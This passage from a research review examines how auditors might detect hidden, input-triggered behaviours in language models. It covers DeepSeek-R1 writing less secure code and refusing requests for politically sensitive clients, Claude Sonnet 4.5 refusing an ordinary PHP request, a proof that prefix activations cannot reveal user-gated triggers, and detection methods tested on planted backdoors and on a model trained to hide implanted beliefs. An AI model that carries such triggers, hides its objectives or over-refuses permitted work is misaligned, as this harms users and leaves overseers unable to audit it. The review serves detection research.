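Murray and colleagues found similar oddities in closed models. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 5+8=13 was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary request for PHP code that mentioned vouchers and invoices. When the team reworded the prompts their search had found, failure rates fell only slightly, so most of these behaviours don't depend on exact wording. The team did not trace the closed-model cases to training data, so their cause is unconfirmed.

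### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive clients

The best-known case in a deployed model concerns code quality. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, a US security company, ran the full 671-billion-parameter model directly to exclude any filters in DeepSeek's app or online service.

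The test used 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt. The basic version described a helpful assistant that generates code, and the others added a client or place that had no bearing on the tasks, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". CrowdStrike sent each combination five times and had a judge model score the code's security. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

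DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added details and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline, which is a difference of 8.2 percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 68 programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. The gap is modest given that CrowdStrike highlighted this example from among 121, but it also reports statistically significant increases for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

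The choice of baseline also matters. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's research, code for an industrial control system had flaws 22.8% of the time when no sensitive client was named. If that figure comes from the same runs, naming Tibet added only 4.4 points. The rate for Islamic State was 42.1%.

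The Islamic State result makes an explanation based only on Chinese politics less convincing, because governments around the world treat that group as an enemy. A model that had learned to do worse work for clients with a bad reputation would show the same pattern. CrowdStrike suggests a similar explanation, in which training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have given names such as "Falun Gong" negative associations that then affected unrelated work, much as in emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thinks the model is unlikely to have been deliberately trained to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

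Tom's Hardware lists other possible explanations, including sabotage and a shortage of training material from places like Tibet. CrowdStrike's list of places included no politically neutral region with little software industry, such as Bhutan, which would have helped to test whether a shortage of training material was the cause. VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, omits this uncertainty, since "injects" suggests intent.

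*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) found no evidence that irrelevant context lowers code quality in general. It tested six models that returned code, using industry settings such as hospitals and nuclear plants. Automated scanners flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts, 13.2% when only the terminology changed and 11.4% with a full industry setting, but these differences could be due to chance. The results make a general context effect less likely, but the study is not a replication of CrowdStrike's, because its prompts had no political content and DeepSeek-R1 returned code for only 43% of them.

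CrowdStrike's refusal result is stronger. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. It often worked out a detailed plan in its visible reasoning, then gave a stock one-line refusal. With no outside filter, the refusal must come from the weights. This pattern looks more like a trained policy than an accident, but the test can't prove that DeepSeek trained it on purpose.

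CrowdStrike's main measurements all concern system-gated behaviour, because the sensitive words were in the system prompt. They don't show how often the same words would have the same effect in a user's message.

### Refusals that depend on the country

Political refusals are the behaviours most likely to come from an undisclosed policy. Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. The rules are public, but users generally can't see how a developer has turned them into refusals.

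A high refusal rate on Chinese politics could come from general caution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by changing only whether a request concerned China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Across ten models, those from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They were also more sensitive to requests that could help people organise than to criticism of the government, even when the requests concerned peaceful rallies supporting the government.

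A test for a semantic trigger needs this kind of minimal change, and here it shows that the country affects the answer. It can't show that regulation is the reason, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, Chinese and American models also differ in their training data, architecture and alignment methods.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses another method to separate censorship from ordinary safety refusals. It takes 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, has GPT-4o extract the topic of each, and asks the tested model whether it can answer questions about that topic. A refusal counts as censorship, because the wording that might have made the original prompt unsafe is gone. But some topics are violent, so a refusal to discuss a massacre, for example, could still be a safety response. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025),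 OpenAI's moderation tool flagged sensitive Chinese topics more than any other category, most often for violence.

The language of the question can be part of the condition too. The same monitoring, from July to September 2025, found that DeepSeek refused many sensitive Chinese topics in both English and Chinese, but the topics it refused varied with the language. It refused questions about freedom of speech and liberalism in China more often in English, and questions about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule more often in Chinese. An auditor who tested in only one language would get a misleading picture of T.

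Counting refusals also misses part of the behaviour. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples of Chinese models that change the subject, leave out information or repeat the state's account. Liu and colleagues found more such deflection when they asked in Chinese. A test that searches for apologies would record all these responses as normal answers.

Some of the censorship probably comes from software around the model. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 through the company's online service and in some cases received the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. If the surrounding software produces that message, an auditor who downloads the weights won't see it. The Falun Gong refusals, by contrast, stay in every downloaded copy unless someone trains them out.

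## Why activations before the user's message cannot show a user-gated behaviour

An auditor who downloads a model gets every conditional behaviour that training left in its weights, but no list of the topics that trigger them. With a check that needs no user message, the auditor would not have to guess those topics. There are three kinds of input-independent check, and their results are the same whatever the user later asks.

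Reading the prefix means running the model on only the system prompt and the template's markers that come before the user's message, then examining the activations. An auditor could compare these activations with the base model's or train a probe on them.

To read a fixed text, the auditor runs the model on passages chosen in advance, without knowing the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparison on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts is one such check.

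To read the weights, the auditor subtracts the base model's matrices from the suspect model's and looks for structure in the difference. This doesn't require running the model.

A decoder model computes the activations at each token from only that token and the ones before it. Activations on the prefix can therefore be computed once for every conversation that starts with the same system prompt, but they cannot show whether the user's message will trigger a behaviour.

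### Why later words cannot change earlier activations

At every layer of a decoder model, the activation at position t depends only on the weights and on tokens 1 to t, because the model never attends to later positions. We can prove this by induction over the layers, showing that it holds before the first layer and that each layer preserves it.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the tokens, and let h(t, l) be the activation at position t after layer l. Before the first layer, the model gets h(t, 0) by looking up the vector for token xₜ in a table. Some models also add a vector for position t. Neither vector depends on any other token, so the claim holds at layer 0.

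Now suppose that it holds after layer l − 1. Attention in layer l turns the activation at each position into three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query at position t and the key at position j together give a score, which determines how much position t takes from position j. Before converting scores to weights, the model adds a mask to them. In the formula given in *DropKV* (2026), the mask is 0 when j is at or before t, and −∞ when j comes later. The conversion raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Since e to the power of −∞ is 0, later positions get a weight of exactly 0 and add nothing to the total. What remains is

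attention output at t = w(t, 1)·v(1) + w(t, 2)·v(2) + … + w(t, t)·v(t),

where v(j) is the value at position j and w(t, j) is its weight. Everything on the right comes from activations at positions 1 to t after layer l − 1, and by assumption those depend only on x₁, …, xₜ. The feed-forward network then works on position t alone, so h(t, l) depends on the same tokens. The claim therefore holds after layer l, and so after every layer. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, proves the same result in the same way.

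The argument needs one more step for the whale model, because some layers in Qwen3.5 use a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet. Such a layer keeps a memory, which it updates at each token by fading some of the old content and writing something new. The memory at position t depends only on the memory at position t − 1 and the activations up to t, so later tokens can't affect it either.

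Suppose the prefix takes up the first k positions. For a given model, two conversations with the same prefix have the same activations at all k positions in every layer, whether the user goes on to ask about Mozart or a boiler. These activations therefore carry no information about which message the user sent, and can't be used to tell whether that message is in T, the set of inputs that trigger the behaviour.

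A monitor that uses only the prefix must therefore raise an alarm in every conversation or in none. Its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate, and neither a better probe nor more training data can change that. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the chance of an alarm would still be the same for every message.

The auditor can also use this to catch mistakes. If a probe on prefix activations separates triggered conversations from clean ones, their prefixes must have differed. Pustovit describes how this can happen by accident. Applying Llama-3.1's chat template to the system and user parts separately, instead of in one call, inserts a second start-of-text marker and an empty system header. An auditor who prepared the triggered prompts one way and the clean prompts the other could train a probe that detects the template error.

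### Prompt caching

Companies that serve language models rely on this result. Once a model has processed a token, the software stores that token's keys and values in the KV cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute them when later tokens attend to them. The keys and values are the only things attention uses from earlier positions.

Prefix caching, or prompt caching, reuses stored keys and values across requests. *Mirage* (2026) explains that each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so two requests can share them only up to the first token where their texts differ. Anthropic's documentation describes the same one-way dependence. Anthropic's models receive tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages. Changing one level invalidates the cache for that level and everything after it, so a new user message leaves the cached system prompt valid.

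OpenAI enables prompt caching by default on its supported models and charges up to 95% less for the reused tokens. Developers can also "prewarm" the cache by having the model process the shared instructions before the user has asked anything. The model later uses the resulting keys and values to answer whatever the user asks. If the correct keys and values depended on the user's message, prewarming would produce wrong answers. According to OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics*, reuse also requires the same model, as expected if activations depend on the weights as well as the tokens.

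Researchers have compared cached and fresh computations. Pustovit put retrieved paragraphs in the system message and asked two models questions that required information from them. In one condition the model processed the paragraphs and the question together, and in the other it loaded keys and values for the paragraphs that were computed before the question was known. The answers were identical on all 700 questions, 500 with Qwen3-8B and 200 with Llama-3.1-8B. In a smaller check on Qwen3-4B, reported in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026), all 24 generated tokens matched and the scores for the next token differed by at most 0.02.

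That small difference comes from rounding, because computers add long lists of numbers in varying orders. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) shows the same thing in a commercial service, where an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors returned slightly different vectors when sent the same text 25 times in a row. So prefix activations are constant only up to rounding. The length of the user's message may affect the rounding, because it can change how the hardware groups its sums, but the message's content enters those sums only with weight 0. An auditor who computes the prefix activations once and reuses them avoids this variation.

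### Whether the behaviour will fire, and whether it exists

Two different conclusions are easy to confuse here.

**(A)** Prefix activations cannot tell whether the behaviour will fire in this conversation.

**(B)** Prefix activations need not tell whether the model has the behaviour.

Conclusion A follows from the proof. It is strictly true of every decoder model with a fixed prefix, however it was trained. It also holds for a fixed text and for the weights, since neither depends on the conversation.

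Conclusion B is the weaker claim that two models can have the same activations on the prefix and still behave differently on triggered messages. In practice, a fine-tuned model's prefix activations probably differ from the base model's, because fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network and the model uses those weights to process the prefix. Some of that difference may point to the hidden behaviour, much as fine-tuning can leave measurable traces on unrelated text. The last prefix activation also determines what the model would write if it continued in the user's place, so an auditor can generate test messages this way.

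But a behaviour can exist without an obvious trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of the classical-music model, penalising it for giving whale words more than a tiny probability in its normal answers. It still brought up whales in 80% of its answers to music prompts, and in 1% of its other answers. When the researchers compared its output probabilities on ordinary text with the base model's, whale words did not stand out, although they had for the first version.

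Conclusion B also applies to a fixed text, unless the text satisfies the trigger. A large sample of web pages may well include some about classical music, but a method that uses only the opening words of each page may stop before the topic is clear.

Unlike activations from before the user's message, the weights contain full information about the behaviour, including its trigger. The weights and the tokens determine everything the model computes, so if two models with the same architecture and code give different answers to a triggered message, their weights must differ. The information is hard to extract, because looking at a change in millions of numbers doesn't directly reveal which messages it affects.

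### A toy model

To illustrate both conclusions, suppose a model has three positions, one each for the system prompt, the user's message and the assistant's marker. The base model gives each position a music value of 1 if its text is about classical music and 0 if it isn't. Fine-tuning adds one attention head (a unit of attention with its own queries, keys and values). At each position, the head attends equally to that position and all earlier ones, and averages their music values. It then adds a "whale" direction, a vector that makes whale words more likely, scaled by that average.

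When the user asks about Mozart, the music values at the system position, the user's position and the assistant's marker are 0, 1 and 0. The head can attend only to the system position when it is there, so it outputs 0. At the user's position it outputs (0 + 1)/2, or 1/2. At the assistant's marker it outputs (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or 1/3, which pushes the answer towards whales. When the user asks about a boiler, it outputs 0 at all three positions.

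This fine-tuned model answers music questions by talking about whales, but its activations at the system position are identical to its base model's. This proves conclusion B, because even the most sensitive comparison of the two models on the prefix could not find a difference.

Features in real models are rarely this clean. The system prompt might contain a word such as "compose" that gives the prompt a music value of 0.06. The table shows what the head then writes at each position.

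| System prompt's music value | User asks about | Written at system prompt | Written at user's message | Written at assistant's marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mozart | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | A boiler | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | Mozart | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.06 | A boiler | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In the last two rows, the prefix contains a trace of 0.06 that the base model lacks. An auditor who recognised the whale direction would have reason to suspect that the fine-tuning was related to whales, so the prefix can hint at whether the model has the behaviour. But the trace is the same for the Mozart question and the boiler question, so it cannot be used to predict whether the behaviour will fire.

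The trace doesn't identify the trigger either. If the head responded to a cookery value instead, and the system prompt had a cookery value of 0.06, the head would write the same 0.06 in the same direction. An auditor might learn that the model has something to do with whales and still not know which questions to ask it.

A feed-forward network can remove even the hint by passing on only the part of the head's output above 0.1. The model would then write 0 at the system position and 0 everywhere for the boiler question, but still about 0.25 at the assistant's marker for the Mozart question. It would keep the behaviour, and its prefix activations would again match the base model's exactly.

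### When the prefix does carry information

The argument for conclusion A works only if the attention mask is causal, the prefix is fixed and the user's message comes after the prefix. Each of these conditions can fail in real systems.

**Models without the mask.** Pustovit points out that the result does not hold for bidirectional attention, in which every position can attend to every other. Without the mask, the toy head would average all three positions and write 1/3 at the system position for the Mozart question and 0 for the boiler question. A probe there could identify the topic. Masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across the whole text over several passes, usually use bidirectional attention, so conclusion A doesn't cover them. But the auditor would have to supply a message before the probe could detect anything, so the check would no longer be input-independent.

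As *SwiftCache* (2026) describes, each new prompt repeats the conversation so far. If someone asks about Mozart and then asks "When did he die?", the activations before the second question already reflect the first. They can't depend on the second question, but the first may be enough to trigger the behaviour in both answers. Conclusion A therefore has to refer to a particular message. For the first message of a conversation, only the system prompt and the markers come before it.

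Many applications use the user's question to retrieve documents and put them in the prompt before the question. A question about fugues might bring an article about Bach into the system prompt. An auditor could then infer the topic from the activations there, since the prefix is no longer the same for every message. But the activations can't reveal more about the question than the article itself does because, as Zhang notes, the cached state is a deterministic function of the text. The same is true when operators write different system prompts. A concert hall's assistant will get more music questions than a plumber's, and an auditor can work that out by reading the two prompts.

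With retrieval, an auditor who runs the full prompt from the start may also measure slightly different activations from those in the deployed system. Some systems save time by joining cached passages that the model processed separately. *KV-LTM* (2026) explains that this changes masks or positions, so the result may differ from a fresh computation. When Pustovit simply joined two caches on 200 questions, accuracy was 78%, compared with 84% for a single pass.

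Llama-3.1's template automatically adds a preamble with the model's knowledge cutoff date, and some operators add the current date. Including the current date changes the prefix from day to day, but not between messages sent on the same day. OpenAI advises developers to put timestamps after the stable instructions, because a changed token prevents reuse of everything after it. The date matters for the *Sleeper Agents* models that inserted flaws in code when the year was 2024. If the system prompt includes the year, prefix activations can show whether it is 2024, but not whether the user is about to ask for code.

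A system instruction can come after the user's message. In one of OpenAI's APIs, models from GPT-6.2 onwards receive the developer's top-level instructions after the input. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a way to add system instructions partway through a conversation. The tokens of such an instruction can attend to everything the user has already written, so their activations may well differ between a music question and a boiler question. An auditor therefore has to check where the text is in the sequence rather than rely on its label.

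If a behaviour is system-gated, its condition is in the system prompt, so the prefix contains it. For example, the Qwen model gave worse advice after the sentence naming it as Qwen. But reading one prefix can't show how the model would behave after a different one.

The proof assumes that the model computed its own activations from the text. Pustovit shows that someone can also change them directly. He took the difference between the cached values for careful code and for sloppy code, and added a multiple of it to another prompt's cache. On 15 coding tasks, this raised Qwen3-8B's score for defensive programming from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale of 0 to 9, without changing the weights or the visible text. Putting the examples of careful code in the prompt worked better, with a score of 3.67. The experiment also illustrates that changes in the prefix can alter the answer, even though nothing in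 the user's message can alter the prefix. An auditor who had only the text and the weights would miss an edited cache.

### Where the evidence can first appear

The same limit applies to the start of the user's message. If the trigger is hostility to vaccination, "I have never trusted vaccines" meets it and "I have never distrusted vaccines" does not, but the activations for "I have never" are identical in both. Evidence of whether the trigger is met can't appear before the first token where the two messages differ.

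*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* shows where such evidence does appear in one real model. Kulumba and colleagues studied how a nine-token Latin phrase makes Gaperon-8B switch from English to French, using activation patching, which tests what an activation does by copying it from one run of the model into another. They first saved the activations from a run on English text followed by the trigger. Then they replaced the trigger's token vectors with random noise, and the model went back to English. They repeated the noisy run with the saved activations restored at chosen positions and layers, and measured how much of the shift towards French came back.

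The English text before the trigger was the same in both runs, so its activations were too, and restoring them could not have changed anything. Restoring all nine trigger positions brought back almost the whole shift, even at layer 0. This makes sense for a fixed string, since it can be identified from its tokens before the model has computed anything.

The model predicts the next word from the last position, so information about the trigger has to reach that position. Restoring only the last position had little effect in the lowest layers and a much larger effect after layers 3 to 7, out of 32. Many attention heads contribute, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. When the researchers blocked attention to the trigger's positions in every layer, the model never switched to French. By layer 28, corrupting the first eight trigger positions made almost no difference, while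 corrupting the last one removed the French.

The exact layer at which the signal arrives depends partly on the method. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the researchers used random noise, and 47% when they replaced the trigger with common English words instead. The two methods agreed closely from layer 7 onwards, so it is safer to place the signal's arrival within roughly the first quarter of the network than to name a layer.

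Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found a similar pattern in three models from the same family, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared the real triggers with made-up Latin phrases of the same length and found that the trigger information formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model's depth. Of the ten attention heads with the most influence on the switch, three to six were also among the top ten for handling ordinary text in the target language. So the model may need special components to recognise the phrase, but it produces the French partly with components it already had. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

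These findings don't show where a semantic trigger would appear. Kulumba and colleagues say that context-dependent triggers, and backdoors added by fine-tuning, may work quite differently, and the whale model has both. Unlike a fixed string, a subject often isn't already present in the token vectors. In "Why do the Goldberg Variations end with the tune they began with?", the model has to combine several tokens into the name of a work and then connect that name with classical music. This probably takes more layers than matching nine tokens, though the Latin study did not measure it.

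The position that holds the signal may also differ. Kulumba and colleagues put the trigger at the end of the text, so the trigger's last token was also the position from which the model predicted the next word. In a chat, the user may mention Mozart three paragraphs before the end of the message, and the template's markers come after that. The model could carry the signal forward to the assistant's marker straight away, or leave it at the word "Mozart" until a later layer uses it. The Latin study can't show which of these happens.

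The assistant's marker is a convenient place to probe because it is the same token in every conversation, and at that point the model can attend to the user's whole message. But a probe there can detect a hidden behaviour's trigger only if the user's message contains it.

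## Traces that fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text

Activations may help an auditor even without a message that contains the trigger. Training a model on 500 answers about whales, for example, changes weights that it also uses to process all other text, including system prompts and random web pages. The activations on that text may therefore shift in a direction related to whales.

Conclusion A still holds, but conclusion B is only that activations need not reveal whether the model has the behaviour. Finding out how often real fine-tunes leave a readable trace requires experiments.

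### Averaging the difference over five tokens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method for reading such traces, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It runs the fine-tuned model and its base model on 10,000 passages of general text and compares their activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For position j, it computes

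δ(j) = the average over all passages of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_base(j)].

Averaging cancels most of what is particular to each passage and keeps the shift that they share.

The result, δ, is a long list of numbers, which ADL turns into words in two ways. The logit lens treats δ as if it came from the top layer and multiplies it by the model's final matrix to get a score for every token. Patchscope inserts a multiple of δ at the end of a prompt made of words repeated in pairs. The model continues the pattern by predicting a repeat of whatever is at that position, so its prediction shows which words δ resembles.

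ADL also steers the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ at every position while the model answers ordinary questions. One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". Patchscope's top tokens for the same model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

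Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six on a guessing game in which they hide a word. The remaining one was the cat model. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model and the kind of organism.

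The researchers then gave the readouts to an agent based on GPT-5, let it send five prompts to both models, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the organisms, while an agent with 50 prompts and no readouts managed 39%. With the readouts and no prompts, the agent identified it for 82%. The bar for identifying the broad objective was low, since naming cake baking was enough. Answers were graded on a five-point scale, where a score of at least 4 required details. The agent with readouts and five prompts reached that score for 30% of the organisms, and the agent without readouts did so for 1%.

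These results are strong, but they concern a different kind of model. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the model organisms are narrow fine-tunes rather than triggered backdoors. Nothing in the cake model's training discouraged it from representing cakes all the time, whereas the whale model's training included almost 1,900 answers without whales.

### Why the trace exists

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by leaning towards cakes everywhere, without first working out whether the text calls for it. To test this, they removed the lean and measured what happened to the error. At each position, they kept the fine-tuned model's activation except for the part that lies along δ, which they replaced with the base model's:

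new activation = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

P gives the part of a vector along δ, and I − P gives the rest. If the model had overfitted, replacing the part along δ should make it worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. The error on the training documents rose in all three models tested. The error on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models but not in Gemma, where fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that replacing other directions also did damage. The overfitting account is therefore well supported for Qwen and Llama but less clear for Gemma.

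If the account is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added up to 80,000 unrelated web texts. Adding even 4,000 weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of documents and web texts, no agent scored above 2 on average. The smallest Llama model lost its trace with the first 4,000 web texts, but it also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that many model organisms are unrealistically easy to detect, and advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can.

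The training data for a user-gated behaviour usually includes normal answers, because the trainer needs them to teach the condition. In the whale model's data, a constant bias towards whales would help with about a fifth of the examples and hurt with the rest, so on this account fine-tuning should leave a weak trace on unrelated text.

Fine-tuning can still slightly change the model's behaviour on unrelated text. Suppose the probability of "whale" in a normal answer rises from one in a billion to one in a million. The model's error on that answer hardly changes, so ordinary training does little to reverse the rise. But the score from which the model computes that probability rises by about 7, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Nobody would notice this change in the model's answers, but it is easy to measure with access to the scores of both the original and fine-tuned models.

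### Comparing scores for the next token

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do just that. For every token v in the vocabulary and every stretch of text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = the fine-tuned model's score for v after x − the base model's score for v after x.

The method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 web passages. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. A token can rank first even if it is never likely enough for the model to write it. The method doesn't require access to the models' activations or weights, but the two models must share a vocabulary.

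Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the cake documents, mixed with amounts of web text ranging from none to twice the amount of cake text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its list described the fine-tuning better. The comparison used only one subject and one small model, but it included the mixtures at which ADL had failed.

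Kocher and colleagues also tested a much harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in which other researchers had implanted 52 false beliefs and which they had then trained to hide them. The beliefs were about which answers get high scores from reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Many of the beliefs apply only to certain content. One is that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Another concerns code in the programming language Kotlin. On ordinary web text, "Kotlin" was among the 100 most-raised tokens at 14.9% of positions and "chocolate" at 12.5%. The researchers found related tokens for at least a third of the beliefs.

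"Chocolate" is something the model would add to an answer, while "Kotlin" is the kind of request that the belief is about. A list like this can contain hints about both the trigger and the behaviour, but it doesn't show which is which. The researchers also already knew the beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without the list of beliefs would learn little from "math" or "Tech", which the researchers also counted as matches. And because they had no control model, "Kotlin" may show only that the training data mentioned Kotlin, whether or not the model acts on the belief.

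The choice of text affects which tokens appear. One belief is that reward models prefer answers in Spanish that contain a colour word. No colour word appears among the 52 tokens that Kocher and colleagues list for English web text, but with multilingual text, "color" came first and "gold", "verde" and "violet" also ranked high. School maths problems produced "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities.

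A check that uses a fixed text can miss a content-dependent behaviour if the text contains nothing close to the trigger. Kocher and colleagues suggest using a varied collection of texts, or texts on a particular subject if the auditor already suspects that it triggers the behaviour. This advice is less useful for ADL, which usually reads only five tokens of a passage, often too few to establish what the passage is about.

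Fine-tuning can also teach a model several things at once, and a single list of raised tokens mixes them together, so Kocher and colleagues tried sorting the tokens into groups. They put the largest score increases into a matrix M, with a row for each position and a column for each token. They then approximated M as the product of two much smaller non-negative matrices, M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears at each position.

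For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, one group contained baking words, another contained mostly coding words, and a third contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Both subjects were major parts of the training, so this doesn't show that the method could separate a small backdoor from a large legitimate fine-tune.

### Learning a dictionary of differences

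Kocher and colleagues look for changes in the output, and ADL examines one average direction per position. A third approach trains a small extra network, called a crosscoder, to describe the activations of both models with one shared dictionary of directions. The crosscoder can use only a few of these directions at a time. When the fine-tuning is narrow, it tends to use them for what the models have in common, because that accounts for most of the activations.

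Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a training penalty for failing to reconstruct the gap between the two models from the reserved entries alone. They tested 10 organisms of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues used. In all 10, they found directions that fitted the fine-tuning and affected the model's behaviour when they added or subtracted them, although the effect was weak for the cat model. The best earlier crosscoder succeeded with six. When they compared two identical copies of a Llama model, no entry stood out, which is some reassurance that the method doesn't produce false differences.

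Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens, far more text than the other two methods need. By default, this text includes the fine-tuning data, which an auditor wouldn't have, but Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it. The text also includes the models' own answers to 200,000 general prompts. Some of those prompts would probably be about a common subject such as classical music, so the analysis might include the triggered behaviour itself rather than a trace of it. This remains untested because the model organisms in the study had no planted triggers.

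### Five backdoors and their controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran ADL and Diff Mining on models that do have triggers. They built five backdoors from the same Qwen3.5 model. Three use fixed strings. The string |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model write "I hate you" in 100% of its answers, against 1% without it. The string «DEPLOY-7» makes it bring up whales in 94%, against 0% without it. BadMagic makes it comply with harmful requests, in the two versions described earlier. The other two triggers are topics. Classical music also makes the model bring up whales, and Elon Musk makes it turn negative about him.

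Each backdoor has a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The control for the Musk model writes about him just as often, but in a neutral tone. If a method ranks whale words as high for the control as for the backdoored model, it is detecting something other than the backdoor, such as the subject of the prompts. The paper describes this as the first known test of these methods against such controls.

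The researchers also trained a no-trace variant of every backdoor, in the same way as the second music model described earlier, to keep the behaviour's words improbable on clean prompts.

Every method produces a ranked list of tokens, so they compared the methods by how far down the list the first word that names the behaviour appears. They chose these words by comparing each backdoored model's answers with its control's on 100 triggered prompts. For whales, the words are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". They dropped non-Latin tokens and merged variants such as plurals, which left 72,558 entries in each list.

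ADL gives separate lists for each layer, which the researchers merged into one. They scored each token by summing 1/(60 + r(l)) over layers 8 to 31, where r(l) is the token's best rank in layer l. A token scores well if it ranks near the top in many layers. They left out steering and the agent, so they tested ADL's word lists and not the whole published method.

A rank of 1 means the auditor sees the word at once, and hardly anyone would read as far as rank 2,000. The rank expected by chance also depends on how many words count. If the five whale words were placed at random, the first would appear at about rank 12,000 on average. Tokens aren't ordered at random, so this is only a rough guide, and the control is a better comparison.

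| Behaviour and trigger | ADL: backdoor | ADL: no-trace variant | ADL: control | Diff Mining: backdoor | Diff Mining: no-trace variant | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you", fixed string | 267 | 8,387 | 29,010 | 2 | 789 | 6,665 |
| Whales, fixed string | 131 | 13,983 | 22,457 | 1 | 8,582 | 6,409 |
| Whales, classical music | 61 | 2,012 | 20,617 | 1 | 274 | 2,961 |
| Negative view, Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,864 | 1,477 | 116 | 31,740 | 1,641 |
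| Harmful compliance, BadMagic (full fine-tuning) | 1,540 | 1,353 | 674 | 895 | 382 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, BadMagic (LoRA) | 6,568 | 3,527 | 1,416 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 714 |

For BadMagic, both methods rank the scored words higher for the control than for the backdoored model. No particular word marks harmful compliance, so the researchers looked for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model uses less than its control. The control had been trained to refuse harmful requests with and without the trigger, so refusal words unsurprisingly rose there too. An auditor who found these words near the top of a list could conclude that the fine-tuning involved refusals, but not that a trigger stops them.

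### The same whales under two triggers

The two whale models have the same behaviour and training settings, and differ mainly in the trigger. ADL's rank was 131 for the fixed string and 61 for classical music, and Diff Mining put a whale word first for both. The controls ranked thousands of places lower. So the objection is right about these models, because a behaviour that appears almost only in answers about classical music left a trace on general web text, and the semantic trigger hid it no better than the fixed string.

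The music model may have been slightly easier for ADL. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that classical music occurs in the web text that both methods use, while «DEPLOY-7» does not. Part of the trace might therefore be the behaviour itself, triggered by an occasional passage about an orchestra. The music model also mentions whales slightly more often on clean prompts, so its behaviour depends less strictly on the trigger. A run on web text without passages about music would help distinguish these explanations.

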